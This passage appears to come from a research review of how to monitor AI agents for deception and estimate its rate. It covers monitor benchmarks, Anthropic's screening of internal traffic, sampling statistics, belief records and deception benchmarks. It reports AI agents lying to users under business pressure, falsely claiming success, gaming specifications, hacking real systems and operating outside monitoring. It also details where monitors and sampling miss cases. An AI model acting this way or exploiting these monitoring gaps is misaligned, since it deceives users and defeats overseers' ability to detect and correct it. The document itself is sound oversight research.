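Yang, Hu and colleagues (January 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. The benchmark has 3,010 examples from question answering, coding and reasoning tasks. Half show misbehaviour, and each of these has a harmless counterpart. There are three kinds of misbehaviour: breaking safety or permission rules, changing a correct answer to match a hint in the prompt, and exploiting a loophole in a task or its grading instead of doing what was intended (specification gaming).

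The best monitors missed less than 10% of the misbehaviour and the worst about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. So the models differ partly in how readily they flag anything, much as Bond and DePaulo found with human judges. But some models did worse than others on both measures, so they were less able to tell misbehaviour from harmless behaviour.

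Monitors asked to quote their evidence missed fewer violations of safety and permission rules, but raised many more false alarms on harmless answers. Quoting helped little in detecting that a hint had influenced an answer, perhaps because the signs of that influence are spread through the text. It may also help little with a deception that depends on two distant turns, but the benchmark can't show whether it does, because most of its texts are only tens to several thousand tokens long.

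*CT0* (October 2026) tested a two-stage monitor on 236 records of agents at work. A fast check decides most cases and passes the rest, 9.3% in this test, to a slower step that writes out an analysis. The two-stage monitor caught 103 of 125 risky records, compared with 91 for the slower step alone, but it also flagged 35 of 111 safe records, compared with 20. At the two-stage monitor's false positive rate, the screen in the example above would flag about 3,100 honest transcripts instead of 495. The two methods' overall accuracy was too close to distinguish with a sample of this size.

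A much simpler monitor can be useful if it suits the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. Some of these agents may have been honestly mistaken, so false success is broader than deception. The study's simple detector counts words and two-word phrases in customer-service transcripts. It takes about a millisecond per transcript, compared with about four seconds for a call to an LLM judge.

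| Share of transcripts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The best LLM judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of transcripts. Comparing it with the detector is somewhat unfair to the judge, because its precision and recall imply that nearly half the transcripts in its test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the detector's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of transcripts could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. But the judge was barely better than chance, and it would have caught only about 15% of the false successes in the detector's transcripts. Advani found that the judges treated confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

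The detector depends on familiar vocabulary, so it performs worse on new kinds of transcripts. A standard measure of a detector is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%. This detector scored 94% when training and test transcripts came from the same tasks, 83% on new tasks, and 67% when moved between airline and retail customer service. A simpler version improved from 70% to between 79% and 83% after training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. Even a very cheap first stage may therefore need some human labels from the collection it will screen.

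### Anthropic's screens

In April 2026, Anthropic described how it monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview. It used two monitors, both versions of Claude Opus 4.6. One read the model's output, including its reasoning, and the other also read the prompts. The second monitor read a quarter of the exchanges in which common agent programs took actions, but only 0.2% of most other traffic that involved tools.

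This monitor flagged about 1% of the exchanges it checked. A second stage then discarded 95% of those flags, leaving about one exchange in 2,000. After further automatic summarising, researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from both monitors.

Anthropic tested the second stage by inserting five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five transcripts, this result is compatible with a recall from about 28% to 99%. The company regularly changes this stage's filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the result may not apply to later versions.

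The screen found several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. It also dropped two incidents that its first stage had caught, in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably discarded these incidents because it was screening for more dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the monitors it uses in training. It chose a substantial minority of them at random, by text search, or by other methods that didn't depend on the monitors' scores. It reports that it did not see many important misses. This is the right kind of audit, but we can't calculate a limit on recall from the hours spent without knowing how many transcripts were read.

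Sampling can exclude a case before it reaches any monitor. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. At that rate, each exchange has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

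A larger search in September shows what a screen can do when its target leaves an obvious trace. Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three such incidents. It missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff found a fourth incident there in August while gathering material for METR.

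The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. This process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. A pattern scan was a sensible first stage because internet access usually leaves addresses in the log, but deception has no such marker.

### Choosing a threshold

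The simplest way to set a threshold is to base it on how many transcripts people can read. If a team can check 880 transcripts, it might reserve 300 for an audit and set the threshold so that the monitor flags 580. Using all 880 on flagged transcripts would find more cases of deception, but the team would learn nothing about what the monitor misses.

Lowering the threshold brings smaller and smaller gains. In Advani's data, 1,000 transcripts contain about 70 false successes. The 50 highest-scoring transcripts contain about 36 of them, the next 50 about 15, and the next 100 about 12. That last group still has more cases than the roughly seven expected in a random sample of 100, but people have to read over eight transcripts to find each one.

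*ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that test computer security, recommends choosing between two settings. One keeps recall high at low cost, and the other raises recall as far as possible before precision collapses. The paper recommends this over a single score combining precision and recall because missed violations and false alarms have different consequences. It also warns that people who receive too many false alarms may start approving cases without proper attention.

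A team that wants to compare one month with another should keep the threshold fixed and let the number of transcripts it reads vary. If it always reads the 580 highest-scoring transcripts, the threshold moves whenever the scores change. An increase in deception could then leave more deceptive transcripts unread without raising the number of flags.

A threshold that flags few single turns can still flag a large share of whole transcripts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that checks each of an agent's calls to its model. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. The share would have been 69% if flags had been independent, but they tended to fall in the same episodes.

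The problem is much worse at 2,000 turns. With a false positive rate of 5% per turn, an honest transcript would receive about 100 false flags. If errors on different turns were independent, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one turn in 39,000 to flag only 5% of honest transcripts. Errors usually aren't independent, so a project should set the threshold using whole transcripts of the length it plans to screen.

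### Combining monitors

A second monitor helps most when its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose we add such a monitor to the 10,000-transcript example, with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. Reading everything that either monitor flags would find about 98 deceptive transcripts instead of 85, but people would have to read about 1,060 transcripts instead of 580. A fair test would compare the two monitors with a single monitor whose threshold is low enough to flag the same number of transcripts.

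In practice, the gains from combining monitors can be small. Advani found that the cheap detector and the LLM judge caught partly different cases, but combining their scores raised the measure described above only from 83% to 86%. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* found no detectable gain from adding a cheap text check to a detector that used the same input.

Giving monitors different inputs may work better. In September, Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when its input included this reasoning, and about 50% when it was given only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. In another incident, the monitor flagged the run because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but did not flag the rest of the content.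 Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have flagged both incidents, at roughly twice the cost.

### Deception that the designers did not expect

Critics of triage object that it finds only the kinds of deception its designers had in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar argument in *Anthropic Risk Report* about Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm. If developers have prepared for each item on a list, their success with those items is weak evidence of how they would handle something unexpected.

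The strongest experimental support comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues, who trained a small model as a monitor. Training on examples of insecure code cut its miss rate on similar code from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. When they trained it on all 153,581 training examples, it missed 70% of a kind of specification gaming that was not in the set, compared with 49% before any training.

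A general-purpose LLM with a broad instruction searches more broadly than a trained classifier, but people still have to decide what to search for and where. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months.

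Reading transcripts at random avoids the designers' assumptions, but works only for fairly common behaviour. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a kind of deception that appears in one transcript in 10,000. To detect anything that rare, a project also depends on users' complaints and visible damage. According to the August summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered agents running outside its automated monitoring only because one of them had deleted many jobs.

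## How can a deception rate be estimated from many cheap labels and few human ones?

In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, only 1% are deceptive, but the screen flags 5.8% because most of its flags are false alarms.

The flag rate is also a poor guide to changes in the deception rate. If deception doubled to 2%, the screen would flag 6.6% of transcripts. It would flag the same share if deception stayed at 1% and the false positive rate rose from 5.0% to 5.8%, perhaps because the agents had started a new kind of task.

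This gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of all flags wrong.

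A project can correct the flag rate by having people label a small number of transcripts. Statisticians have developed several methods for this, which differ greatly in how many human labels they need.

### Correcting for known error rates

The oldest method comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, show that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and give a correction. The flag rate has two parts, correct flags and false alarms:

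flag rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With a flag rate of 0.058, a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.950, the estimated deception rate is 0.008 / 0.80, or 1.0%, which is correct. If people had estimated the specificity as 0.945, the result would be 0.003 / 0.795, or about 0.4%, and at 0.940 it would be negative. An error in recall matters much less. Using 0.80 instead of 0.85 gives 1.07%.

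To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 7,300 honest transcripts. With 300, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, which becomes about three points in the corrected rate. An estimate that imprecise is useless for a behaviour with a true rate of 1%.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to recommendation systems that sometimes suggest items missing from a catalogue. For one film dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

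Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for LLM judges and give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. One advantage they note over newer methods is that the correction still works if deception is more common in the new collection than in the labelled one, provided the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. A project might therefore measure recall and specificity once and reuse them.

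*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates from one model for another could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model. On biology questions, the denominator of the fraction above, recall plus specificity minus one, was 0.09 when one judge graded a Gemma model's answers and 0.38 when it graded a Qwen model's. The same could happen with deception. Suppose two models each deceive in 1% of transcripts, but the judge's specificity is 95% for one and 94% for the other. If researchers use 95% for both, the second model's estimated rate is 2.2%.

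Using a judge may not save any human labels compared with having people label a random sample and report the share they find deceptive. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using eight models that judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. The corrected judge needed fewer human labels than random sampling in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. In the best pairing, random sampling needed 1.45 times as many labels as the corrected judge.

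By their formula, the deception screen needs about 7.6 times as many human labels as random sampling for the same precision. The real number is higher, because the formula leaves out the work of finding the deceptive transcripts needed to measure recall. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, people reading at random would have to read about 100 to find each deceptive one.

### Prediction-powered inference

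Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a method that doesn't require separate estimates of recall and specificity. The judge labels everything, people label a random subset, and the difference between the two on that subset corrects the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (human label − judge's label) over the subset

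Suppose people read 300 transcripts chosen at random. They find that the screen wrongly flagged 15 of them and missed no deception. The average correction is −15/300, or −5.0 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.8% − 5.0% = 0.8%.

The method is right on average whatever the judge's error rates, but in this example it is very imprecise. The number of false alarms in a sample of 300 typically varies by about four up or down, which moves the estimate by about 1.25 points. With 19 false alarms instead of 15, the estimate would be −0.5%. If people ignored the screen and counted the deceptive transcripts in the sample, they would find three on average. That count typically varies by about 1.7, which moves the estimate by about 0.6 points.

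Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance. When the judge has labelled a very large collection, the variance for each human label is:

(1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (1 − recall) − (prevalence − flag rate)²

The variance of the estimate here is 0.0495 + 0.0015 − 0.0023, or about 0.049, divided by the number of human labels. For a random sample that ignores the screen, the numerator is prevalence × (1 − prevalence), or 0.0099. Using the screen in this way therefore makes the variance about five times as large. With the same recall, the screen would reduce the variance only if its false positive rate were below about 0.85%.

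Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average over the subset)

The estimate does not use the judge's labels when λ is zero, and it equals the basic version above when λ is one. The best value here is about 0.145, which reduces the variance to 0.0088. That saves about 12% of the human labels needed without the judge, or 35 out of 300. Even this saving is uncertain, because the project has to estimate λ from a sample with about three deceptive transcripts.

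The share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between the human labels and the judge's. The correlation is only 0.34 here, because most flags are wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that basic prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using human labels for 10% of each dataset. The 90% confidence intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with basic prediction-powered inference, and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. But the standard formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide from the roughly 41 to 49 human labels in each dataset alone, so the judges, which were weak, appear not to have reduced the number of human labels needed.

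Chen and colleagues show that the tuned version is the best possible in large samples when the judge only answers yes or no. Saving more than 12% therefore requires better labels from the judge or a better choice of which transcripts people read.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately

Stratified sampling by flag means drawing one random sample from the flagged transcripts and another from the rest. The estimate weights each group by its true size:

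estimate = 0.058 × deceptive share of the flagged sample + 0.942 × deceptive share of the unflagged sample

If people sample both groups at the same rate, the variance is 0.0088, the same as with tuned prediction-powered inference. The two methods use the same information, so combining them would gain nothing here.

The larger saving comes from sampling the groups at different rates. About 14.7% of flagged transcripts are deceptive, compared with 0.16% of the others, so labelling a flagged transcript reduces uncertainty much more. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate by making each group's share of the labels proportional to its size times its standard deviation. For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's deception rate.

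The standard deviation is 0.354 for the flagged group and 0.040 for the unflagged group. Multiplying each by its group's size gives about 205 and 376, so the flagged group should get 205/581, or 35%, of the labels, although it contains only 5.8% of the transcripts. The variance falls to 0.0034, about a third of that for a random sample.

| Method | Variance for each human label | Human labels needed to match 300 random ones |
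|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the screen | 0.0099 | 300 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.075 | about 2,290 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.049 | about 1,480 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.0088 | about 265 |
| Stratified, equal sampling rates | 0.0088 | about 265 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 0.0034 | about 100 |

These figures assume that the collection is much larger than the sample and that each label covers a whole transcript. If people label several turns from each transcript, the design effect makes the estimates less precise.

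Neyman allocation requires rough knowledge of the deception rate in each group, which is what the project is trying to find out. If the screen had missed 765 deceptive transcripts instead of 15, the unflagged group would be much more varied than the project assumed and should have received 93% of the labels. With only 65%, the estimate's variance would be about a third higher than with a random sample that ignored the screen.

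A less extreme split protects against this with little loss of precision. If the flagged group gets 20% of the labels and the screen works as expected, the variance is 39% of a random sample's, compared with 34% under Neyman allocation. If the screen has missed 765, the variance is only 9% higher than a random sample's.

The usual confidence interval can be too narrow when the sample from the unflagged group contains no deception. With 300 labels, Neyman allocation gives 106 to the flagged group and 194 to the unflagged group. There is a 73% chance that those 194 contain no deception, in which case the usual formula gives zero uncertainty for the unflagged group. But by the rule of three, up to about 1.5% of that group could be deceptive, which would add 1.5 points to an estimate of about 0.85%.

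The best split of human labels between flagged and other transcripts also differs depending on whether the goal is to estimate a rate or to find cases. Reading all 580 flagged transcripts and 300 others, as in the earlier example, finds about 85 cases. Under Neyman allocation, people would use the same 880 labels on about 311 flagged transcripts and 569 others. They would find only about 47 cases, but the standard error of the estimated rate would fall from 0.21 points to 0.17.

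### Evidence from tests with LLM judges

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these uses of a judge in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data that people had already labelled in full. They hid the human labels, let each method select about a quarter of them to reveal, and compared each estimate with the true average.

On data about which of two answers people preferred, random sampling without groups had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than dividing items into ten groups by the judge's score and sampling each group at the same rate. With the groups in place, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5.3%.

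Unequal sampling rates were riskier. Liu and colleagues used the judge's scores to predict how much the human labels would vary in each group, and set the sampling rates accordingly. Across 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence, the effect on error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, and the error fell for 13 systems. In the worst case, the judge rated every answer in its highest-scoring group as almost certainly supported by the evidence, so the method cut that group's human labels from 25 to 5. People had found that the evidence supported only 77% of those answers.

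A deception monitor could fail in the same way if it assigned unflagged transcripts a very high probability of being honest. This could happen if it relied on agents' confident closing messages, as the judges in Advani's study did.

Choi and colleagues tested stratified sampling without an outside judge by grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of labels, 2.46 when labels were allocated in proportion to group size, and 2.41 under Neyman allocation calculated from the true rates. Neyman allocation added little because the groups' accuracy rates differed much less than the rates of deception in flagged and unflagged transcripts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly finds that unequal sampling saves the most when a judge predicts human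 ratings well in some groups and poorly in others.

When labels are scarce, using more groups can make the estimate less accurate. In one test with 100 labels, Liu and colleagues found that a design with 40 groups, 30 of which had only two labels each, was less accurate than a design with half as many groups.

### Sampling by suspicion score

Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no. A project can then make each transcript's chance of selection depend on its score, and correct for this by inverse-probability weighting. Each sampled transcript counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

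estimate = (1 / *N*) × sum of (label / chance of selection) over the sampled transcripts

Here *N* is the size of the collection, and the label is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. A deceptive transcript with a 50% chance of selection counts as two, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator in 1952. Hansen and Hurwitz had published a version in 1943 for samples that can include the same item twice. Stratified sampling is a special case. In the 300-label example, each deceptive transcript from the flagged sample counts as about 5.5, and each one from the unflagged sample as about 49.

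The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every transcript has some chance of being selected. If a project never samples transcripts with low scores, it will miss any deception in them, and no weighting can correct for this.

Very small chances of selection are almost as bad. Suppose the 15 deceptive transcripts that the screen missed each have a one in 1,000 chance of being selected. In 98.5% of samples, none of them appears, and the estimate averages 0.85%. In the rest, usually one appears and counts as 1,000 transcripts, which adds ten percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every sample gives a figure too low or far too high.

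Dobi and colleagues use this kind of sampling every day at Pinterest. An item's weight depends on how many people saw it and on its risk score raised to a power, plus a small constant that keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero. An LLM labels the sampled items, and people check some of them. Across three types of rule violation, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.

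They also simulated a collection in which 0.5% of items broke the rules. Using the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Squaring it narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the scores became less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

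A project can limit how much any one transcript affects the estimate by setting a minimum chance of selection for human labelling. Giving each of 10,000 transcripts at least a 1% chance uses about 100 human labels and ensures that no single deceptive transcript adds more than one percentage point to the estimated rate. With a minimum barely above zero, one transcript could still add far more.

### Choosing items where the judge is unsure

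*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines weighting with prediction-powered inference. People are more likely to label items where the model is uncertain, and the estimate relies on the model's predictions for the rest. The confidence intervals remain valid because some confident predictions also get human labels and the human labels are suitably weighted. Zrnic and Candès report that the method matches the accuracy of existing approaches with far fewer labels.

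The number of human labels saved depends on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, warn that the approach can be brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy. They restrict the sampling rule to smooth functions of the scores and learn the one with the lowest variance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead has a second model answer each question ten times, groups questions by how much its answers vary, and assigns more labels to the groups with the most variation.

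Simpler methods can do as well as active selection. Liu and colleagues tested a version of active selection designed to tolerate poor uncertainty scores. For 18 of 19 systems, it beat a similar procedure that chose items uniformly. But it beat a simpler method, which divided items into ten groups by score and sampled each group at the same rate, for only four systems. Comparing a new method only with uniform sampling can therefore make it look more useful than it is.

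### If the human labels are wrong

All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. So the methods estimate the share of transcripts that people would label deceptive if they read them all.

If annotators catch 80% of deceptive transcripts and never flag an honest one, the estimate in the 10,000-transcript example approaches 0.8% instead of 1%. False alarms distort the estimate more. If annotators catch every deceptive transcript but also flag 1% of honest ones, the estimate approaches 2%. Collecting more labels narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

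A project could apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the annotators themselves, but it would need to know their specificity to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Reducing their errors is more practical. Dobi and colleagues check their LLM's labels against the majority vote of three people. If three annotators each wrongly flag 1% of honest transcripts and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly flags only 0.03%. Voting doesn't remove errors that the annotators share.

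Annotators' errors can also depend on how the project chose the transcripts. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) notes that active selection methods usually assume labels are equally reliable for every item, and argues that this assumption can fail when annotators have AI assistance and nobody can observe their effort. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed annotators the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biased them towards agreeing with it. If annotators accepted one in ten of the screen's false flags, the estimated deception rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.5%.

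Annotators should therefore label flagged and unflagged transcripts in a mixed order, without seeing the flags. If the unflagged transcripts came in a separate batch, only about one in 600 would be deceptive, and people tend to miss more when targets are that rare. Those misses would also distort the estimate most, since each deceptive transcript in the unflagged sample represents about 49 in the collection.

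## Do structured records of what the model believed make labelling easier?

In the invented transcript, validation fails at turn 340, and at turn 1,710 the model claims it passed. An annotator reading from start to finish reaches the claim about 36 reading hours after seeing the failure. A belief record, which tracks what the model knew and said at each turn, puts the two turns next to each other.

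### What the record contains

Each row describes one proposition at one turn. These are the rows for the two turns that matter in the example, with the fields listed down the side:

| Field | Turn 340 | Turn 1,710 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | The work has passed validation | The work has passed validation |
| Evidence shown to the model | A failed run, visible from turn 341 | No validation run since turn 340 |
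| What it concluded | Not stated | Not stated |
| What it told whom | Nothing | Told the user that validation passed |
| Later correction | Nothing to correct | None by turn 2,000 |

Sorting the rows by proposition brings together two turns that are 1,370 turns apart in the transcript. The annotator can see that the agent reported a success, that the only run it had seen had failed, and that it never corrected the report. They still have to check both passages, but they don't have to search the transcript for them.

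The evidence field contains what the model saw, even if that was wrong. If a faulty tool had reported a pass at turn 340, the agent's claim would be an honest mistake, as long as the agent had no reason to doubt the tool. The field should also give the last turn at which the evidence was visible to the model. If compaction removed the failed result at turn 800, the entry would read "visible from turn 341 to turn 800".

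Records need separate fields for what the agent concluded and what it told its user, because users often can't see an agent's reasoning. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found lower scores on the honesty test MASK when the judge considered only the final response, so in some cases the model's reasoning matched its beliefs but its answer did not. An annotator who treats honest reasoning as disclosure to the user would miss these cases.

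### Building and using the record

First, a model reads the transcript and extracts every relevant tool result, claim and disclosure, with its turn number and an exact quotation. Reading the invented transcript in 40 windows and comparing the notes would cost about $5 with Claude Opus 5.5.

Next, the model groups rows about the same proposition, which is difficult because the wording varies. For example, the log might record a failure as an error code, while the agent tells its user that "all checks are green". The model also has to separate rows about different tests or different versions of the work.

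A program or a model then flags each statement that conflicts with the latest evidence the agent had seen at the time. Finally, a person reads the linked passages and decides whether the statement was deceptive.

Suppose the agent makes 40 claims to its user and this comparison flags five of them. If each flag links to four turns, the person reads 20 turns, or 1% of the transcript, in about half an hour. Adding the two turns on either side of each linked turn raises the total to about 2.6 hours. Searching by hand for the evidence behind all 40 claims takes almost eight hours, and reading the whole transcript takes 52.5 hours.

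*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a similar tool, which builds a graph that lets a reviewer follow links from an agent's claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. A program copies the messages and tool results from the log, and a model then groups them and adds the links. The tool keeps the logged material separate from the model's additions so that reviewers can tell what was recorded from what was inferred. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with one data-analysis session and one coding session.

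A record is less useful if the agent writes it, since an agent that misleads its user could also falsify the record. *LEDGER* avoids this by reading the session's logs instead of the agent's account. Someone could still alter the logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of systems for tracing agents' work, found that the descriptions it reviewed did not report protection against tampering. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes a stricter format that ties each claim to an ordered set of evidence references and to a version of the source. A checker accepts the record only if it can reconstruct every part and all the parts agree.

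### Asking the model what it believes

A belief record is an inference about what a model knew, based on what it had seen. Researchers can also ask the model directly, before or apart from any situation that might give it a reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*. In each example, a prompt gave the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance in a press release. Separately, the researchers asked neutral questions about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief about the fact.

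Ren and colleagues found that an LLM judge was unreliable when it compared the statement with the belief directly. They had the judge convert each into a value for a fixed proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a program then compared the values. If the values differed, the statement counted as a lie. The linking step in a belief record works the same way. On 150 examples, the automatic result matched the result from manual labels 86.4% of the time.

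Separating what a model believed from what it said also made it possible to measure honesty apart from accuracy, which a test that only checked whether statements were true could not do. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more often correct about the facts but tended to score lower on honesty.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends the approach to conversations in which agents use tools. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 customer-service cases about matters such as refunds, deposits and insurance claims. In 64 of them, a written policy entitles the customer to something the company would rather not provide. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the policy requires, with no customer or business goal in view. The researchers score the conversation for deception only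 if the model answers correctly. The 16 models with published figures answered between 89% and 100% of these questions correctly.

When the agents had a private business goal but no instruction to lie, the average rate of deception across 18 models was about 25%. The rate was near zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and above 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the agents' prompt included instructions to deny the customer's claim and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69%. Without either kind of pressure, the models with published figures made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations, which suggests that few of the false claims under pressure were ordinary errors.

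The neutral question shows only that the model knew one fact. In about a third of the conversations with uninstructed lies, the agent told the customer about the entitlement at some point, so the lie may have been about something else, such as an invented fee. Leaving out these conversations lowers the deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models in this comparison. With a real transcript, investigators also don't know in advance which question to ask, whereas a belief record can cover any proposition that comes up during the run.

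### A minimum standard for the judge

The judge in KnownLieBench fills in twelve fields for each conversation, including whether the agent made a false claim and the exact words it used. A program turns the fields into labels and counts a lie only if those words match something the agent said.

On each of two sets of 30 items, the researchers required a judge to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with human labels and to have people reject at most 15% of its lie labels. The 15% limit applies to one minus precision, not the false positive rate. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met this standard, and three other models did not.

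A judge can therefore meet the standard on a balanced test and still be wrong about most of what it flags in practice. The reader in the first section would reach a kappa of 0.75 and pass if half the transcripts were deceptive, but would fail both requirements if only 2% were.

Thirty items are also too few to measure kappa precisely. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with a kappa of 0.64 on one set of items and scored a perfect 1.00 on the other.

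### AgentDecept

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, published in October 2026, comes closest to using a belief record to label deception. In the first stage, its judge extracts the agent's claims, the results of its actions, what it disclosed to the user, and the important facts it had learned, with the turn by which it had learned each one. A program rejects any quotation that doesn't appear in the transcript. In the second stage, a separate call decides whether the agent deceived the user, using only the extracted facts and not the transcript.

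Feedback from turn *t* counts as knowledge only from turn *t* + 1 because an agent writes its whole message, including any code, before the code runs. If it writes "All records updated" above code that then fails, it can't have known about the failure. If its next message omits the failure, the judge can treat that as concealment.

Zhang and colleagues require evidence of earlier knowledge for concealment and evasive wording, but for falsification they require only an explicit claim and a result that contradicts it. Their criterion for falsification is broader than the definition used here, which requires that the agent had reason to believe otherwise when it made the claim. A project that adopts their format should require an earlier turn as evidence of what the agent knew for all three types.

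Each of the 477 tasks puts the agent under pressure, such as a message from a manager, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. The judge also receives a reference run of the same task without the pressure. The reference run shows what an agent could have achieved, but the judge can't label the tested run just by comparing the two. For example, if the reference agent deleted a set of emails and the tested agent did not, the judge still has to check what the tested agent saw and reported.

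The judge assessed each run three times, and at least two verdicts had to agree. The rates below leave out undecided runs.

| Model | Decided runs | Judged deceptive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 114 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 77 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 62 | 15.0% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 66 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 59 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 29 | 6.2% |
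| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 10 | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 7 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0 | 0% |

The rates for the two OpenAI models are the least certain, because the judge left 63 and 72 of their runs undecided, compared with at most 18 for any other model. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is also one of the models in the table. It marked doubtful cases for human review, but Zhang and colleagues note that this mark doesn't mean a person has labelled the case.

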